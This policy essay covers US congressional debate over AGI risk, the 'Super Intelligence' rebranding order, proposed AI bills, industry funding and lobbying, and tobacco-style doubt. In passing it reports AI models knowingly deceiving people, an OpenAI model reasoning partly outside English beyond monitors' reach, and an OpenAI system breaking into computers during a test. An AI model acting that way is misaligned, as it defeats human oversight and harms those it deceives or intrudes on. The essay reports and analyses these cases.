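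No witness doubted that AI posed a serious danger, and none represented a company that builds frontier models. The senators who wanted to keep up the pace therefore had no expert on the panel to quote. They talked about China rather than disputing the forecasts. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry and described policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place".

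Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned why China would let rogue AI agents loose in its economy when it controls that economy so tightly and severely restricts the internet. Those controls are a good reason to expect China to regulate domestic uses of AI, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow its research, since a state can censor chatbots and still race to build a more capable model.

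Gallego then asked Hobbhahn when people would no longer be able to follow what AI systems were communicating. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet, and that training other models to translate would be "very brittle". Earlier hearings had mostly produced predictions, but this answer gave the senators a dated fact they could check.

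Hawley used the testimony to support a liability bill, summarizing its rule as "if you break it, you pay for it". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents and said that voluntary commitments were not enough. Blumenthal promoted a testing bill that he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Kokotajlo's forecast influenced the subject of the hearing more than the senators' proposals. The press accounts do not report any senator basing a proposal on the date he forecast.

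Kokotajlo made two requests, and only one depends much on the forecast. He wanted far more transparency from the companies, which would be worth having even if automated research took another 20 years. He also wanted the government to redirect computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for that research, and he suggested 10% as an example. That would cut research computing by four fifths and leave 1.8 times as much for everything else, including safety work and services to customers. Someone who thinks automated research is distant or harmless would see this as a large loss for little gain.

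### "Super Intelligence" as the official term

On 29 September, the day before the hearing, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order that directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". He had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the order applies the term to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

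That definition comes from a statute on AI research that Congress passed at the end of 2020. It covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It sets no minimum level of ability, so an email filter that predicts which messages are junk meets it. Federal usage therefore now applies the term "Super Intelligence" to such a filter.

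The order changes no legal definition by itself. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that the order applies to future letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. But Trump also told his science adviser to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress, possibly with changes to the definition of AI, and only Congress can enact the proposal. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as 60 days, which ended on 28 November.

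A new statutory definition that kept the present scope would leave the law without a separate word for the systems that experts disagree about, while one that required superhuman ability might exclude ordinary AI from programmes and duties written for it. Even now, an official who told a committee that an agency already uses superintelligence would be correct under the order, but would badly mislead any member who understood the word as Kokotajlo uses it.

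Other officials have rejected the term "superintelligence" or used it inconsistently. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on X in December that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model close to the "high bar" of real superintelligence. The State Department calls a supply-chain agreement its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but refers to "AI" four times on the same page. Six of the 12 research projects that the Energy Department announced under the new label have "AI" in their names.

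With the rebranding, the White House also reversed its public view of how advanced AI was. In August 2025 Krishnan had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Thirteen months later, in an order quoted by Giella, Trump wrote that the technology increasingly represented "a new era of Super Intelligence". The administration opposed strict regulation both times, arguing first that the alarming forecasts were wrong and then that the technology was too valuable to lose. Its policy evidently did not depend on its estimate of the technology. Trump did acknowledge some danger when he spoke to the press about AI on 4 December, saying that "sometimes it might be too super".

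Alexandr Wang played down talk of AGI timelines in 2023, when he was head of Scale AI. But by late 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and, according to Giella, wrote publicly that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI without limits. He was using the researchers' sense of superintelligence, which federal agencies had just stopped using.

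### Which bills depend on AGI being near

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the strictest proposal in September and unveiled it on the 23rd. Their bill would ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions.

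The ban on superintelligence depends less than any other part on AGI being near, although it sounds the most dependent. If nobody can build such a system for 50 years, the ban restricts nobody during that time. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy have little reason to oppose the ban, as long as the definition is tight. The people with the most to lose are those who expect superintelligence soon and expect it to be good. However, "capable of destroying humanity" is not a tight definition, and no one has a way to test for it.

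The pause is different because it would stop work as soon as it took effect. It would give people more time to prepare if the danger is close, but if the danger is decades away or unreal, it would delay useful products and give competitors an opening. Casar said that the bill would not pause every AI system and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Limiting the pause to some systems would reduce these harms but not eliminate them.

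The list of precursors could have practical effects soonest. Hobbhahn told the Senate that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive would cover models already on sale, whatever anyone believes about AGI. The department would have to decide how much deception counts, so it would face the scientific dispute again when writing the rules.

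Hawley's bills are based more on what has already happened. The liability bill would make companies responsible for reckless design and users responsible for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. A company that thinks its models are safe should expect to pay little. Liability works less well for the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, and no court could compensate anyone after a catastrophe as large as the one Kokotajlo fears.

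The Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill is the most clearly designed for uncertainty. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, foreign adversaries turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. Of these risks, experts disagree most about loss of control, and the tests would produce evidence about it.

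| Proposal | Main effect | Does the case for it need AGI to be near? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley liability bill | Developers and users pay for reckless conduct | No |
| House audit bill | Independent security audits of the most powerful models | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal power to halt a model | No, though the power is worth more if systems become hard to control |
| Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill | Energy Department tests for loss of control and other incidents | No |
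| Sanders and Casar: ban on superintelligence | Forbids systems that exceed human cognition | No, if the definition is tight |
| Sanders and Casar: ban on precursors | Forbids systems that deceive or help design weapons | No, and it may cover existing models |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Stops advanced development until rules exist | Mostly yes |

Supporters of the pause could still defend it without a date. Sanders told reporters that it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where AI might go next, and that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not be allowed to make their products more advanced. He treated the developers' uncertainty as a reason to stop them, much as Greene had treated her own uncertainty as a reason to keep the states free to legislate. His argument is strong against a company that says it cannot control its own systems, but weaker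 as a general rule, because nobody knows where most new technologies will lead.

Some allies had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement. Ro Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

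Any such agreement would need the support of the president, who had just told the United Nations that he opposed international control of AI. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress for a pause and a ban.

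## How far AI resembles tobacco and climate

People on opposite sides of the debate over AI's dangers accuse each other of behaving like cigarette companies. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) likened researchers who dismiss the danger to people who deny climate change, and cited tobacco and oil companies as a warning about what to expect from the AI industry. Other critics think the industry benefits from warnings about AI. Four features of the tobacco campaign help check both accusations: strong evidence of harm already existed, the companies privately knew it, they hid their role in disputing it, and they wanted delay.

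### Was there a settled finding to obscure?

Yampolskiy writes that there is a "broad consensus" on the importance of dealing with AI risk. He cites open letters signed by thousands of people and the safety centres at universities and companies. These are good evidence that many people want more work on safety, but someone can want that and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. He also concedes that the evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He therefore calls people who doubt the danger from superintelligence sceptics, and keeps "denialism" for those who reject the risks of existing AI.

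The expert panels haven't reached a settled finding either. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society of AI researchers, was sceptical that machines would escape human control on a large scale. The International AI Safety Report describes a split among experts on the same question.

On feasibility, most researchers recently sided with the sceptics. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites a 2025 AAAI survey of nearly 500 AI researchers. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. So companies that told investors AGI was close were the ones disputing the majority view. (The question was about scaling alone, and the survey predates the advances of 2026.)

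This puts warnings about AGI closer to James Hansen's position in 1988 than to the Surgeon General's in 1964. Hansen turned out to be right, but scientists who doubted him in 1988 were engaged in ordinary scientific disagreement. The researchers alarmed about AGI may also turn out to be right, but that wouldn't show that their critics were dishonest.

Some narrower claims are much better established, such as the claim that AI systems can break into computers without permission. International Business Times' *Nvidia's CEO Is Telling America To Stop Fearing AI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker, calling the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". Huang also told policymakers not to write rules for scenarios that have not materialised. The article appeared on 23 July, the day members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" because an OpenAI system had carried out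 a break-in of this kind during a test. Huang was entitled to dispute a forecast, but his advice would have been a poor guide to the break-ins. He doesn't think AGI is a fantasy, either. According to an earlier headline from the same outlet, he had declared that "we have achieved AGI".

### Company documents and public statements

The tobacco files are damning because they show that executives denied in public what their own scientists had told them. No court has opened the AI companies' files on catastrophic risk as Judge Kessler opened the cigarette makers'.

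Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a private email about AGI that matches what its author was saying publicly. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That same year, Altman publicly called superhuman AI a grave threat. The email suggests he was sincere at the time, and also shows that he already had a reason to race to build AI.

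When an AI company has made differing statements about AGI, it has sometimes exaggerated, whereas cigarette makers understated the dangers of smoking. For example, Anthropic's public announcement in March 2025 gave a firmer date for powerful AI than its filing with the White House did.

The resemblance to tobacco is stronger for nearer-term harms. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes leaked Google documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain topics. It also compares Mark Zuckerberg's opening statement to Congress about Facebook's failings with the tobacco industry's Frank Statement of 1954. Zuckerberg said the company had not done enough to prevent abuse. Leaked emails later indicated that staff had known other firms were breaking Facebook's rules on collecting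 data, and had named Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of the scandal.

None of this is about AGI. The lack of a damning memo about AGI means little so far, because senators in 1965 had not seen one about cigarettes either.

### Who pays the researchers

Abdalla and Abdalla studied how much of academic computer science has taken money from large technology companies. Their title, "The Grey Hoodie Project", refers to Project Whitecoat, a covert effort by Philip Morris to find European scientists with no known tobacco ties who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. They searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and recorded who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They then also counted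 faculty whom one of the companies had employed or whose graduate study it had paid for.

Many people published too little to classify. The table gives each share first among those whose funding was known and then among everyone, counting unknown cases as having no ties.

| Faculty at the four universities | Direct funding, known cases | Direct funding, everyone | Any financial tie, known cases | Any financial tie, everyone |
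|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Those working on AI (135) | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics (49) | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

They also found 17 position papers on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had at least one author with a tie to one of the companies. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at the NeurIPS conference had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for such a company.

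The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it covers only 33 people and counts even an internship years earlier. People who write about ethics receive direct funding at the same rate as AI faculty in general, so these figures are no evidence that companies picked out the ethicists. The four universities are among the richest in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla say their results don't generalise to all academics. They also say they can't prove that the companies intend to influence anyone, because litigation hasn't produced the documents they would need. They argue that researchers who need money will drift towards questions the funders like, whether or not anyone plans it.

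That argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain the disagreement about AGI. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google and Yann LeCun for Meta, and they came to opposite conclusions about the danger. The study is also mostly about fairness and similar topics, and it doesn't sort anyone by their views on AGI.

Those who warn about AGI's dangers also receive funding, some of it from people who own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and long one of the field's biggest funders, invested in the same round. Tallinn funded work on these risks well before Anthropic existed, so his shares can't explain how his concern began. But a legislator who asks a sceptical professor about Google grants should also ask safety researchers about their funding.

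The closest parallel to the tobacco industry's hidden payments concerns competition law. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Google has itself dismissed a critical group's research because the money came from Oracle, a Google rival. The known lapses in the AI debate are milder, such as the company affiliations left out of the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy.

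Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is too weak a remedy, and favour cutting or severely limiting financial relationships between industry and researchers. This would be drastic for a committee choosing witnesses, because by their count a ban on anyone with a past financial tie to industry would leave at most 17 of the 49 people who had published on AI ethics.

### Lobbying, elections and delay

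The AI industry now spends heavily on lobbying in Washington. The government watchdog POGO reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

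Election spending is larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. It compares the industry with oil and pharmaceutical companies.

The AI industry's methods resemble those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, but its aims differ because its money funds both sides of the debate over regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. OpenAI's president and the company's investors funded Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which supports tighter regulation, and Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. The two networks spent $50.7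 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic, which asks for some regulation, spent more on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than Nvidia, whose head calls the main fear nonsense. So Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger rules, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

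Leading the Future partly fits the tobacco pattern. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Companies can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but Congress has not passed a national law, so blocking state rules would in practice delay regulation. The tobacco companies got a similar result from the labelling act of 1965.

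AI super PACs may have gained little from their spending. Most of the Republicans they backed in November lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Cigarette makers held off Congress for decades, but far fewer voters were angry with them then.

Belief in AGI can also delay regulation. The AI Now Institute argues that if everyone thinks AGI is inevitable, governments have an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems harm people. British ministers came close to using this excuse when they said their promised bill was about future models.

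### When companies proclaim the danger

The biggest difference from tobacco is that several AI companies say their product could be catastrophic and cite that danger as a reason to build it before their competitors do.

Statements against the speaker's own interest usually deserve extra credence, but the AI Now Institute doubts that AI companies' warnings about AI are against their interest. In its view, a warning that AI might destroy the world implies that AI is enormously powerful, which attracts investors and customers. Such a warning also feeds the idea of an arms race with China, which draws government support. The institute adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

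In October 2023, Andrew Ng, the Google Brain founder who opposed SB 1047, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large companies which would rather not compete with open-source AI were creating fear of human extinction, and that lobbyists were using that fear to argue for harmful laws. Huang hinted at the same thing in 2026, saying that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", though he named none.

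Hinton replied to Ng on social media that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat didn't fit the theory. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take them back. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are academics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning about superintelligence years before anyone was selling chatbots, so the idea can't have started as advertising for them. Leaving a company can bring its own rewards, such as donors and invitations to testify, but they are a poor explanation for why someone was willing to give up a fortune before receiving any of them.

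Ng's charge also fits poorly with the laws that California and New York passed, which burden the largest companies and mostly spare their small rivals. It fits SB 1047 better, since many developers of open models feared that bill. It also fits Altman's 2023 proposal for licensing, although he had turned against compulsory approval by 2025.

The advertising charge is harder to test. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large AI company, so it would benefit if talk of extinction sold AI. But Huang, its chief executive, thinks frightening stories discourage businesses from using the technology. The warnings may raise the value of companies that train frontier models while lowering everyone else's sales. The institute's point about the arms race has better support. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, several members responded to warnings about losing control of AI by talking about China.

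A warning may be true even if a company profits from it. The charge that AI companies profit from their warnings is a good reason not to treat Amodei's or Altman's forecasts as independent evidence, but it doesn't apply to Hinton's.

### Philosophers' tests for harmful dissent

Some philosophers have tried to define harmful dissent without relying on anyone's motives, which are hard to prove. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that dissent from a scientific claim holds back knowledge if it meets all of these conditions:

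- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

One of their examples is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that acts like oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies linked low doses to health effects, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Toxicologists had agreed that researchers should choose animals sensitive to the kind of substance being tested, so using that strain broke an agreed standard as well as being convenient.

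Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think such tests do more harm than good. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) calls targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". Their later book, *The Fight against Doubt*, argues that any rule strict enough to exclude bad dissent will also exclude useful dissent. Furman's review of the book gives the example of a rule against financial interests. It would disqualify scientists paid by the tobacco industry, but also Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who had money in alternative energy while he chaired the IPCC.

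De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather build trust in mainstream science, because a public that trusts it can ignore many unfounded claims. Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's president, came to suspect mainstream researchers of racism and turned to scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and about 330,000 people died avoidably. This remedy is harder to apply to AI, because there is no settled mainstream view to trust and companies control much of the evidence.

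In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller accepts part of their criticism. He notes that Biddle and Leuschner's conditions don't cover people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or who call childhood vaccines unsafe, because those dissenters work against the drug companies' interests. In his version, dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, spreads the risk of error unfairly, or uses standards of evidence too loose or too slanted to yield knowledge. He suggests that a legitimate process might forbid massive lobbying. In the AI debate, that condition would count against both super PAC networks.

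### A sceptic and a forecaster

LeCun says the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. If he is wrong, the consequences could include human extinction. He opposed regulating AI research while Meta employed him, so one could argue that he worried more about costs to developers than about risks to the public. It is less clear than it was for tobacco that the risk falls on other people, because tobacco executives could choose not to smoke, but extinction would also kill everyone at Meta.

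LeCun doesn't clearly violate scientific standards, because the field has no accepted method for estimating the chance of extinction. For the same reason, his certainty is hard to justify, and so is Yampolskiy's 99% estimate. His dissent therefore doesn't qualify as harmful under Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. It could still be harmful, because they claim only that these conditions are sufficient. *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a later critique of their account, emphasizes skewed science and effective publicity. LeCun has plenty of effective publicity, but his case rests on arguments about what machines can learn, not on a rigged experiment.

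Yann LeCun's case illustrates De Melo-Martín and Intemann's warning. A committee that barred witnesses with a financial interest would have excluded him in 2023 for his Meta salary. It would also have to exclude him now for the opposite interest, because he has since founded a company to develop an alternative to language models and gains if they fall short. Members would then lose a leading advocate of the view, shared by most researchers in the 2025 survey, that scaling won't produce AGI.

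Kokotajlo dissents in the other direction, since he expects AI to be better than people at everything much sooner than the median expert does. If the median expert is right, governments that follow Kokotajlo could delay medicines and other benefits for years. But Biddle and Leuschner's conditions can't classify his dissent as harmful, however good or bad his evidence is, because he accepts large losses for producers to protect the public. Miller's vaccine example shows why that is a gap, since false alarms about vaccines have killed children and the people who raised them were opposing an industry.

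Miller's test at least raises the right question about Kokotajlo, which is who would bear the burden if he were wrong. If computing power were moved away from AI research, as he proposes, the companies would bear much of it and patients waiting for discoveries would bear some. Whether that is fair is a political question, as Miller says of such cases generally. Kokotajlo does reasonably well on standards of evidence, since he told the Senate that his forecast for 2028 was a personal guess.

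A rule about credentials would have kept Kokotajlo, who trained in philosophy, out of the hearing. Yampolskiy wants less weight given to people without formal training in the field. He would also discount most AI researchers, because he thinks building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. A committee that followed both pieces of advice would hear mainly from safety researchers, who are the people most likely to agree with Yampolskiy. It would have missed Kokotajlo's account of how OpenAI works from the inside and his forecast, which anyone can check at the end of 2028.
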